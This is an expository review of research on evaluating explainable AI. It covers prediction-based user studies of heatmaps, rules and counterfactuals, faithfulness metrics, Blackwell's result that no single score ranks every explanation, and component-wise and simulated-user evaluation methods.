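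### Few shared measures and thin descriptions of participants

Pooling requires studies to measure the same thing and report it in full. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 124 papers on recommender systems but could not do a meta-analysis because the evaluation methods differed too much. In *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) identified 30 components of a meaningful explanation in 73 papers and noted that researchers don't agree on what to evaluate or how.

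Studies that use the same word don't always measure the same thing. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a review of 100 articles, found that some studies measured "understanding" by how well people understood the AI system, while others measured how well they understood the explanation. A person could follow the sentence "your debt is high for your income" without knowing how the model weighs the two. The review also found that studies sometimes treat fidelity as a part of trust, and that only one study measured whether similar inputs produced consistent explanations. The System Causability Scale, a questionnaire, is becoming more common, which may make some future results easier to compare.

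Studies often report too little about their participants to show who benefits from explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues reviewed 124 papers containing 158 user studies. Participants' age was recorded in 114 studies, but only four analysed whether it changed the effect of the explanations. Domain experience could matter a good deal if people need knowledge to check an AI's reasons, but only 39 studies recorded it and seven analysed its effect. The recorded ages are also hard to combine, because some studies gave an average, others gave a range, and one described its oldest group only as "above 30". Among participants whose country was known, 44% were in the United States.

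These gaps limit what a meta-analysis can explain. Haag wanted to examine the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanations, and people's trust in AI and knowledge of it, but most studies either didn't report these factors or differed too little on them to compare. The individual experiments suggest that some of these factors, above all the AI's accuracy, determine whether an explanation helps. More studies of the same kind would therefore make the average more precise without showing when to expect a different result.

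## Predicting the model's output: a test of a more direct measure

In forward simulation, people predict what a model will output, so the right answer depends only on the model. Participants can't raise their scores by agreeing with the AI more often, because they don't see its answer. An explanation that increases their trust without informing them about the model shouldn't help either. If this makes the measure less dependent on context, an explanation that scores well on one subject or kind of data should usually score well on others.

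### How a prediction test works

Participants usually begin with training cases, where they see an input and an explanation and then learn the model's output. In the test, they predict the model's output for new inputs without feedback. Their score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a model that identifies birds, keeps this score separate from how often participants name the bird correctly. Someone can recognise a bird and still fail to predict that the model will mistake it for another.

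Prior knowledge can inflate the score, because people who always give the true answer will match the model whenever it is right. Many researchers therefore choose test cases so that the model gets half of them wrong, which lowers this strategy's score to 50% when there are two possible answers.

Explanations can also reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. A LIME explanation, for example, usually comes with a predicted probability, so a participant can read the answer without understanding the model. To avoid this, some researchers hide explanations during the test, while others show explanations that don't reveal the output. Hiding them tests whether people have learned something general about the model, but it also tests their memory.

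### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation to test whether more faithful explanations help people understand a model better. Each of their 200 participants saw 20 training cases and 20 test cases. Each case was a jagged line on a graph, and participants predicted whether the AI would put it in Class A or Class B.

The researchers generated each line by adding one meaningful feature to random fluctuations. The line belonged to Class A if that feature was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The fluctuations produced other peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the one that mattered. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the line belonged to, so the researchers could leave it on screen during the test.

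The researchers assigned the classes themselves instead of using a trained AI, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap would highlight. For three of the four groups, they moved the highlighted region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike, which researchers can't ensure when they compare real methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM.

| Correctness of the heatmap | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
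|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 51 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| Average share of correct predictions | 69.0% | 62.5% | 54.4% | 52.5% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 23.7 | 17.9 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Participants who described the AI's rule correctly | 14 | 17 | 4 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Reducing correctness from 70% to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which further errors in the explanation have little effect on accuracy.

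The results are also consistent with accuracy declining steadily until it reaches the level of guessing, which is 50%. The accuracy of people with 70% correct heatmaps could fall only about four points further before reaching that level. The two drops down to that point were similar in size, at 6.6 and 8.1 points. An easier task, on which people with 70% correct heatmaps still did well, would better test whether there is a threshold.

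The averages also hide large differences between participants. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would manage about once in 170 attempts. If those 23 averaged 90%, the other 28 must have averaged about 52%. A minority learned to predict the AI well, and most of the others probably learned almost nothing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right, and the spread of scores was close to the 11 percentage points that guessing would produce.

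Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the less correct heatmaps were better or worse than no heatmap. But it provides the clearest evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding, because the researchers changed only the position of the highlighted region. It also shows that a faithful explanation isn't enough for most people to understand the model, even when the rule is simple.

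### Good predictions and wrong descriptions

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 described the rule correctly, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. The nine were very unlikely to have done so well by guessing. They may have learned to associate shapes in the highlighted region with a class without being able to put this into words, or used the heatmap successfully while misunderstanding the AI.

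Describing the rule correctly didn't guarantee good predictions either. With 85% correct heatmaps, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only eight of them got at least 16 predictions right. Some of the other nine may have known that peaks and valleys mattered but looked at the wrong ones because the highlighting was slightly off. Short written answers are also hard to code, and the two researchers who coded them initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

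Forward simulation therefore measures an ability that usually comes with understanding but can occur without it. If a bank's staff had to tell customers why the model had rejected them, a prediction test alone could overestimate how well prepared the staff were.

Participants' ratings were a weak guide to how well they predicted the AI's output. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group with 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of the group with 55%, although both groups' predictions were close to chance. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most of the correlations in the other groups were near zero.

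One reason may be that scores reflected differences in knowledge only when some people could learn the rule. If nearly everyone guesses, the best scores are mostly luck, which a questionnaire can't predict. This fits the results at 70% and 55% correctness, but it explains the 85% results less well, because scores there varied more than guessing would produce. However, with about 50 people per group, each correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the difference between the 100% and 85% results could be due to chance.

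### Film reviews and income records

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations that help people predict a model on one kind of data also help on another. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted from a table of facts whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two students took 39 tests in total, predicting a model's outputs before and after they saw explanations. The researchers balanced the forward tests so that giving the true answer would not help.

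Each test used one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave a weight to each important word or fact. Anchor gave a condition under which the model would almost certainly make the same prediction. The prototype method showed a similar case, and the decision boundary method showed a series of edits that would change the output. The fifth combined the other four.

Some of the tests used counterfactual simulation, in which people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the case. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. The first two columns group the results by data, and the last two group the same results by test.

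| Change in accuracy | Text | Tables | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on tables and the prototype method in counterfactual tests produced significant gains. This suggests that the best explanation depends on both the kind of data and the kind of prediction, but the margins of error are 8 to 13 points. LIME's results were about 10 points better on tables than on text, with a margin of error of roughly 13, so the study doesn't establish that LIME works better on tables.

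Participants also rated whether each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model's output better after seeing explanations they rated highly, though the study was too small to rule out a modest link.

One of their examples shows how an explanation can be accurate but unhelpful for prediction. The model judged a review that called a film "bittersweet" to be positive, and Anchor identified that word as enough to produce the judgement. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't indicate what the model would do with the altered one.

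The before-and-after design has a weakness too. Everyone made predictions on the same cases, first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the change. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise the design for this reason and assign different people to each condition instead.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 1,150 online workers and three image tasks. One model distinguished huskies from wolves, but the researchers had trained it on biased pictures so that it relied on the background, such as snow. Another told the leaves of two plant families apart, which lay people can't easily do. The third often confused two species of fox.

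Participants studied five pictures with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new ones. They did this for three rounds, with different pictures each time. Those who got heatmaps saw them only while studying. A control group got heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three rounds for three of the six heatmap methods.

| Correct predictions | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
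|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

The unrelated heatmaps did not significantly help on any task. This gives prediction an advantage over trust and agreement, which empty or random explanations can raise. But how much the real heatmaps helped depended on the task. Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves, perhaps because its broad patches of colour made it obvious that the model was using the snow. Saliency, which marks individual pixels, helped little there but was among the best on leaves. No heatmap helped significantly with foxes.

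The change in ranking on leaves is less clear than it looks, because the methods differed there by only a few points. How well people could predict the model's output without heatmaps matters more. With Grad-CAM, people reached almost the same accuracy on the first two tasks, but Colin and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by dividing people's accuracy with the explanation by their accuracy without it, which gives 1.34 for huskies and wolves and 1.10 for leaves. An explanation can therefore appear much more useful on one task than on another even when people's prediction scores are similar.

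Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the fox task because they show which parts of an image the model uses but not which features of those parts matter. Highlighting on both animals' ears doesn't show whether the model is responding to their shape, size or colour. In line with this, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

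### Do faithfulness scores predict understanding?

The same experiments give little reason to choose heatmaps by their faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues calculated these scores with a perturbation test, which removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as important. Methods that scored well didn't help people predict better. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful.

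Colin and colleagues compared methods that also differed in complexity and appearance, which may explain why their result seems to contradict Baer and colleagues' finding that more correct heatmaps led to better predictions. A very faithful heatmap may scatter colour over hundreds of pixels, while a less faithful one marks a single region that people can remember. The methods may also have differed too little in true faithfulness to affect predictions, and the perturbation test may have measured faithfulness poorly.

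The findings are compatible if faithfulness helps when everything else is equal, but people's ability to use the explanation often matters more. Neither study justifies the common practice of treating a small improvement on a faithfulness metric as an improvement for users. The simulated AI in the study by Baer and colleagues was always right about the task, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a model has learned a false pattern and a faithful heatmap points to something people might reject as irrelevant.

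### Recipes and medicines for aliens

If prior knowledge causes much of the variation between subjects, removing it should make results more consistent. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) did this by asking participants about fictional aliens. In one version, an AI had learned what each alien liked to eat in various situations, and in the other, which medicines suited each alien's symptoms. Every question concerned a different alien, so participants couldn't carry over what they had learned about the last one.

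The researchers wrote the explanations by hand as sets of rules. For instance, an alien that was calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, would want dairy or vegetables. Participants chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checked a recommendation, or judged whether it would still be right if one fact changed. The rules and a dictionary of terms stayed on screen. In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used only the checking task. They describe the recipes as a familiar, low-risk setting and the medicines as an unfamiliar, higher-risk one.

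The results were similar for recipes and medicines. Lage and colleagues found 21 effects that were significant in at least one of the two domains. Nineteen went in the same direction in both, and none clearly reversed.

| Extra time per question (seconds) | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more new concept to apply | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Giving concepts names instead of spelling them out in each rule | 7.9 | 13.0 |

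The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected named concepts to save time. Participants may have lost time looking up each definition before applying the rule.

This is the best evidence that findings about explanations can hold across subjects, but the researchers made the two subjects as alike as possible. The questions had the same logical structure, with foods in one version and drugs in the other. The drugs were for imaginary aliens, so no one's health was at stake and participants had no experience of treating such patients. The study shows that changing the story makes little difference if the form of the problem stays the same, but real subjects usually differ in both story and form.

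The effects also appeared in how long people took, but none of the changes to the rules significantly affected how many questions they got right, probably because the researchers told them to put accuracy before speed. A forward simulation study that reported only accuracy would have found no significant difference between the explanations. Lage and colleagues also analysed data from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because many of the others failed practice questions. The results may therefore not hold for people who struggle to follow such rules.

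### What still changes with the context

Inventing a subject or hiding the names of the classes removes much of people's prior knowledge, but the most helpful kind of explanation still depends on the data. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) showed 340 participants the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" in place of good and bad for wine, or edible and poisonous for mushrooms. If-then rules helped most with mushrooms. For wine, it helped most to give participants weights, so that they multiplied each measurement by its weight and added up the results.

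This variation isn't necessarily a fault in the measure, because a good measure should detect when an explanation suits one model better than another. Wine quality depended on the wine's measurements in a fairly additive way, which weights describe well, while the mushroom data had a less linear pattern, which suits rules. Researchers therefore can't use one dataset to decide whether rules or weights are better in general.

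Results also depend on whether participants can see the explanations during the test. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that rules were harder to use from memory than when participants could read them, while weights were not. A researcher who hides explanations during the test may therefore underrate rules.

The choice of test questions can matter more than the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people how GPT-4, an old language model, had answered a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a variant. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

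Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on how the researchers had altered the question, while adding explanations changed accuracy by no more than six points for any type of question. Scores from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both construct their questions the same way.

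Balancing the test cases also doesn't fully exclude prior knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half of the test cases, so always predicting the true answer would have scored 50%. But on several datasets, the language models scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names. That required matching at least 40% of the classifiers' errors, presumably because the same texts led both to the wrong answer.

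People may also make some of the same mistakes as a classifier, so researchers need a comparison group without explanations even when they balance the cases. Replacing the class names with numbers caused another problem, because the best explanation was then one that revealed the hidden names but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Forward simulation prevents people from scoring well by agreeing with the AI, and researchers can control for the AI's accuracy when they choose the cases. But the score still depends on the data, what people already know, what training they get and which cases they predict. A high score is better evidence of understanding than high trust is, but only for the kinds of cases in the test.

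### Predicting a model and using it well

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured prediction and reliance in the same experiment. The 236 participants worked with an AI that estimated house prices. One group saw no explanations, while others saw feature scores, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give a range instead of a single value. An interval counterfactual might be that the AI would have valued a house €50,000 lower if its living area had been between 85 and 95 square metres.

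| Task | Interval counterfactuals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimate the real price after seeing the AI's estimate | Significantly closer to the real price |
| Predict the AI's estimate without seeing it | No significant difference |
| Choose whether the AI or oneself should estimate the price | Chose the AI significantly more often |
| Make the same choice with three of the ten facts hidden | No significant difference |

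Röber and colleagues describe the first result as better understanding of the model. But participants could see the AI's estimate, so they could have improved just by staying closer to it. Interval counterfactuals did not clearly help in the second task, which tests understanding more directly. The study provides evidence that interval counterfactuals increased reliance when people had all the facts, but much weaker evidence that they helped people understand the AI.

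People can also get better at predicting a model's output without getting better at using the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found this in experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw its formula, which used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and others saw only its estimates. All groups saw the same estimate for almost every apartment.

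People who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But they didn't follow those estimates more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its formula, even though following the model would usually have made them more accurate. The simple formula would have scored higher on a prediction test, while team performance on ordinary apartments would have differed little between the two groups.

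Seeing the formula even did some harm when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this rule corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

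The note helped because correcting a model takes knowledge that a prediction test doesn't measure. Someone who knows the formula can work out that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to the estimate. To decide whether to accept that estimate, they also have to notice that the apartment has only one bedroom and know that few buyers would pay so much for another bathroom.

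## What a measure independent of context would need to do

A measure of explanation quality is independent of context if it ranks explanations in the same order whatever the task, the users, the AI's accuracy and the stakes. None of the measures described so far, including forward simulation, does this. Their failures suggest five requirements for such a measure, each of which researchers could check.

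### Five requirements and their tests

A measure independent of context should judge an explanation only against the model it describes. Team performance also depends on facts outside the model. If a bank's repayment records turned out to be wrong, the measured accuracy of its loan officers would change, even though the explanation described the model as well as before. To test a measure, researchers can attach the explanation to a model that works differently, which should lower the score, and then return to the original model and change which of its answers count as correct, which should not affect the score.

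A score should also separate the explanation's contribution from what people already knew or learned from the AI's prediction. The basic test compares people who see the explanation with people who see the same input and prediction without it. Researchers should work out what someone could score by ignoring the explanation. Martin and colleagues found that a simulated fraud analyst could have done fairly well just by applying a cut-off to the fraud model's score.

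But a comparison group doesn't make scores comparable between tasks. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, Grad-CAM heatmaps raised accuracy by 20 points with huskies and wolves but by 8 with leaves, where people had less left to learn. Those gains were 53% and 32% of the possible improvement. If everyone starts from guessing, as with the alien recipes, researchers don't have to choose between reporting the points gained and the share of possible improvement.

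The measure should give no credit to empty or random explanations. To test this, researchers can add groups that see placebic text, random highlighting or an explanation of another model, each similar in length and appearance to the real explanation. These groups should score the same as people with no explanation, within a margin set in advance. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because small studies often miss real differences. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, showing that two groups differ by less than 3 points takes about 190 people in each.

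A measure independent of context should rank explanations in the same order across populations. Researchers can test this by giving the same set of explanations to groups that differ in expertise, motivation or culture and comparing the rankings. Some disagreement will be noise. With 50 people per group and the same standard deviation, two studies would rank explanations that truly differ by 1 point in opposite orders about 43% of the time, and explanations that truly differ by 5 points about 1% of the time. A measure can therefore only be expected to keep the order of explanations that differ by a useful amount.

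Finally, the measure should help predict results in applications other than those used to develop it. The forecast can combine the measure with facts about the application, such as the AI's accuracy. Researchers would publish the forecast before the new study and compare it with a simple baseline, such as predicting that the explanation will make no difference. The pooled evidence makes this baseline hard to outperform.

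### Why no single score can rank every pair

Even a perfect measure could not rank all explanations for all purposes. The reason comes from work by the statistician David Blackwell in the early 1950s on comparing experiments, where an experiment is any source of information about something unknown. One source is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if an ideal reasoner does at least as well with it on every decision:

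R_u(V₁) ≥ R_u(V₂) for every scoring rule u.

Here R is the best average score that the information allows, as in the earlier value-of-explanation formulas. Blackwell proved that R is at least as high with V₁ as with V₂ in every decision problem exactly when someone with V₁ could produce V₂ by dropping detail or adding noise. For example, a blurred copy of a photograph is never more informative than the original. But two photographs of different sides of a house can't be ranked this way, because neither is a degraded copy of the other.

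The same thing happens with explanations. Suppose a bank's model has rejected an applicant. Fact A is whether lower debt would have reversed the decision, and fact B is whether the model used the applicant's postcode. The facts are independent, each is true half the time, and the reader can't work out either from the application. An adviser needs to know A to decide whether to tell the applicant to pay off debt, while an auditor needs to know B to decide whether to report the bank.

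| Correct decisions | Adviser (fact A) | Auditor (fact B) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% |
| Explanation that reveals A | 100% | 50% |
| Explanation that reveals B | 50% | 100% |
| Explanation that reveals both | 100% | 100% |

When one explanation reveals only A and another only B, no single score can rank them correctly for both readers. Averaging over all decisions doesn't solve the problem. If a share *w* of decisions concern A, the explanation that reveals A averages 50 + 50*w* percent and the one that reveals B averages 100 − 50*w* percent. The first is better only if *w* is above one half, so choosing the weights means choosing a context. Requiring the measure to target the model doesn't avoid this either, because A and B are both facts about the model.

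The explanation that reveals both facts is at least as good as either of the other two for every decision, so we can rank it above them without knowing the context. We can't do this for two explanations when each is better for some decisions.

What the reader already knows can change which pairs of explanations can be ranked. An adviser who could work out A from the application would gain nothing from an explanation that revealed A, so an explanation that revealed B would be at least as good for every decision. The order would be reversed for an adviser who could work out B. No explanation would help an ideal reasoner who already sees everything the model used, so all explanations would tie. Any useful ranking therefore depends on an assumption about what people fail to work out from the information they have.

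Blackwell's result also assumes that readers can ignore what they don't need, but people can't always do this. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected its bad estimates less than people who didn't see it. An explanation can therefore be more informative in Blackwell's sense and still be worse for the people who use it.

### Values over a class of decisions

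Guo and colleagues use Blackwell's ordering when researchers know what a decision is about but not how serious each mistake would be. For example, a doctor may treat a missed disease as worse in a young patient than in an old one. For a fact that is either true or false, Guo and colleagues rely on a proof that researchers need to check only decisions where the person acts if the fact's probability is above a threshold and otherwise doesn't. If one explanation does at least as well as another at every threshold, it does at least as well on every decision about that fact.

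Often, neither of two explanations is more useful at every threshold. In the biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 only if the patient is ill, and skipping it earns a fixed score, which is the threshold. As an invented comparison, suppose half of the patients are ill. One explanation identifies half of the ill patients with certainty and doesn't label anyone else. Another does the same for half of the healthy patients.

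| Best average score | Skipping scores 0.2 | Skipping scores 0.5 | Skipping scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Identifies half of the ill patients | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| Identifies half of the healthy patients | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0.80 |

When skipping the biopsy scores only 0.2, the doctor orders one unless the disease is very unlikely, so only evidence that a patient is healthy can change the decision. When skipping scores 0.8, only evidence of illness can change it. The two explanations tie in the middle column, which corresponds to measuring accuracy, so a study that reported accuracy would find no difference between them even though they suit different doctors.

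Guo and colleagues also suggest taking the lowest value across all thresholds, as a guarantee that holds whatever the stakes. But over the full range from 0 to 1, the lowest value is always zero. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts however unlikely the disease is, so no information can help them. The guarantee is useful only if researchers restrict the thresholds to plausible ones, which requires knowing something about the application.

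The computed values also describe an ideal reasoner, and Guo and colleagues warn that they may rank explanations differently from how well those explanations work in practice. In one of their examples, the task was to judge whether a model had learned from toxic comments, using a list of the one to five internal features that mattered most to its output. The ideal reasoner got nearly all the available benefit from three features, but the accuracy of the simulated auditor, a language model called Qwen3-14B, rose by 2 points with three features and by 4 points with five.

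### Quality relative to a group of users

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* rejects a universal definition of explanation quality. It argues that an explanation is given to someone, so its quality depends on who receives it and what they want to do with it. For example, a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English, as are the coefficients of a linear model to someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers.

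The paper calls the quality of an explanation "intersubjective", meaning that explanations affect similar people in similar ways, so researchers can assess quality objectively within a suitable group. A common division is between developers, experts in the subject and lay users, though the paper recommends finer ones. It is unclear how fine they need to be, since even the three fraud analysts, who had the same job and employer, treated explanations differently.

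The paper assumes that explanations are faithful and considers only qualities that people can judge without access to the model. Its argument therefore rules out a universal measure of whether an explanation is useful, but not one of whether it describes the model correctly.

Any standard measure is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. The paper's case study examined ten question-answering systems from a public leaderboard, where each system also marks the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard scores an explanation by its overlap with the sentences that human annotators chose. These scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of explanation quality, and they became less informative the more developers used them. A measure could therefore meet all five requirements at first and stop meeting them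 after a few years of competition.

### Testing the parts separately

Perhaps some parts of a system can be compared across contexts even if whole systems can't. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose evaluating the algorithm that extracts information about a model separately from the way a system presents that information to people. The algorithm needs tests of correctness, mostly by computer, while the presentation needs user studies in a specific setting, because results with users tend not to transfer to other settings. They compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each unit alone, then larger modules, then the whole application, and finally whether it meets the users' needs.

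Testing an explanation's correctness separately from its effectiveness would show why it failed. An explanation wastes effort if it is correct but ineffective, and is dangerous if it is effective but incorrect. A single trust or performance score can't distinguish a bad algorithm from a confusing chart. LIME alone has three algorithmic parts that developers can change independently: how it divides the input into understandable pieces, how it generates variations of the input, and how it fits a simple model to the results.

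Sokol and Vogt hope researchers will build a library of tested components and assemble explanations from it. On their account, someone who invents a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations would need only computational tests, because people have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly. The evidence doesn't support this example well, since counterfactuals seemed to help lay people decide on loans but the judges ignored them. Sokol and Vogt themselves say results from particular settings, like these, may not carry over to others.

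Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the idea a mathematical form called Bayesian Teaching. It treats explaining as teaching and divides it into four parts. The target Θ is what the user should come to believe about the model, such as which class it assigns to an image. The explanation *x* is what the user sees. The learner model P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that the user will reach the target belief after seeing *x*. The teacher model chooses the explanation:

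P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) ÷ Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′),

where the sum covers all the candidate explanations *x*′, and P(x) can favour simple or cheap ones. Suppose there are two candidates, equally favoured at the start. If the first would lead the user to the target belief with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, the teacher chooses the first with probability 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. Many existing systems just pick the best candidate.

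Testing each part separately would save a lot of work, because five targets, five kinds of explanation and five learner models make 125 combinations but only 15 parts. This works only if the parts don't affect each other, and Yang and colleagues propose a way to test that. Researchers could take the model's answers for three images as targets and show people sets of two, three or four example images as explanations. If the answers rank the same from easiest to hardest to predict whatever the size of the set, the target is independent of the explanations tested. If the ranking changes, researchers have to test that target and those explanations together.

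Much of the evidence in earlier sections suggests that such dependence is common. For example, rules suited the mushroom data and weights suited the wine data. Yang and colleagues caution that passing its test doesn't make a component suitable for every model, user or goal. They add that groups such as engineers and clinicians may need separate learner models, and they leave the question of whether recombined parts work to future research.

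Sokol and Vogt would also disagree with Yang and colleagues about what counts as a test of a component. Yang and colleagues argue that any such test has to be a user study, because an explanation succeeds only by changing what someone believes. On that view, a computational test of faithfulness checks a precondition and doesn't validate the component.

### A theory of how people read heatmaps

The same three researchers, Yang, Folke and Shafto, then built and tested a learner model in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022). They argue that researchers have to test explanations case by case because nobody has a theory of how people interpret them. Their own theory, which covers heatmaps, assumes that people expect an AI to see an image as they do, and that they then compare its heatmap with the one they would have drawn.

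In symbols, the probability that someone thinks the AI put image *x* in class *c* after seeing heatmap *e* is

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) P(c | x).

P(c | x) is the probability people give class *c* without a heatmap. The other term falls exponentially as the heatmap becomes less similar to the regions that people mark as important for *c*. Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the AI called an image a toaster and a 20% chance that it called it a quill. If the heatmap is eight times as probable under "quill" as under "toaster", their estimate for "quill" rises to 0.2 × 8 ÷ (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1) = 67%.

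To test the theory, the researchers used 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the AI had given each image, and another 46 did the same with a heatmap. Other participants drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without heatmaps, people guessed that the AI had chosen the correct label 73% of the time. Heatmaps raised the accuracy of guesses by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 3 points when the AI was right. On 33 of the 89 images, the heatmap made guesses less accurate.

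The theory's predictions correlated closely with people's accuracy on each image (0.86), although the researchers had not planned this analysis. But the predictions started from the guesses of people who saw no heatmaps, so the correlation doesn't show how much the theory's account of heatmaps added. In a planned comparison, including the heatmap gave a small but real improvement, reducing the average squared error by 0.014 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.024).

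The theory could still save a lot of testing. Once people have drawn regions for a set of images, researchers can use those drawings to estimate how people would read heatmaps from any number of methods. But each new set of images needs new drawings and a new control group, and text and tables would need a different way of measuring resemblance. The researchers tested the theory on images they had held back, but all the images came from one task. They did not include random heatmaps or compare experts with lay people, so it isn't known whether the theory holds in either case.

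### Simulated users

Another way to avoid testing every explanation on people is to use a machine-learning model in their place. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, SimEvals. The model receives what a participant would see, learns from examples with the right answers, and then answers new questions. Its accuracy shows whether the explanation contains information useful for the question.

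They compared these simulated users with people on three kinds of question. For forward simulation, they used the results from Hase and Bansal, and both groups did best with LIME, next best with Anchor and worst without explanations. For the other two, they ran new studies with 20 people per condition. In one, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular input rose. In the other, participants judged whether the model had been trained on faulty data, in which the ages of some high earners had been replaced with the average age. GAM, in the table, is a type of model simple enough to show the effect of each input separately.

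| Correct answers: simulated user, then people | LIME | SHAP | GAM | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | 100%, 69% | 65%, 41% | 64%, 46% | 60%, 49% |
| Was the training data faulty? | 76%, 48% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 64% | 67%, 41% |

The simulated users correctly identified which explanations helped people most on each question. The results are also a real example of the problem with facts A and B. LIME was much better than SHAP for one question about a model and much worse for the other, so a single score would have misled people who were asking one of the two questions.

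Smaller differences in the simulated user's results did not carry over to people. When predicting whether the output would rise, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM and worst with no explanation, while people showed the reverse order. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such small differences. They also say that SimEvals should inform user studies, not replace them, because a simulated user has no cognitive biases. Rong and colleagues agree that, for this reason, replacing people isn't yet realistic.

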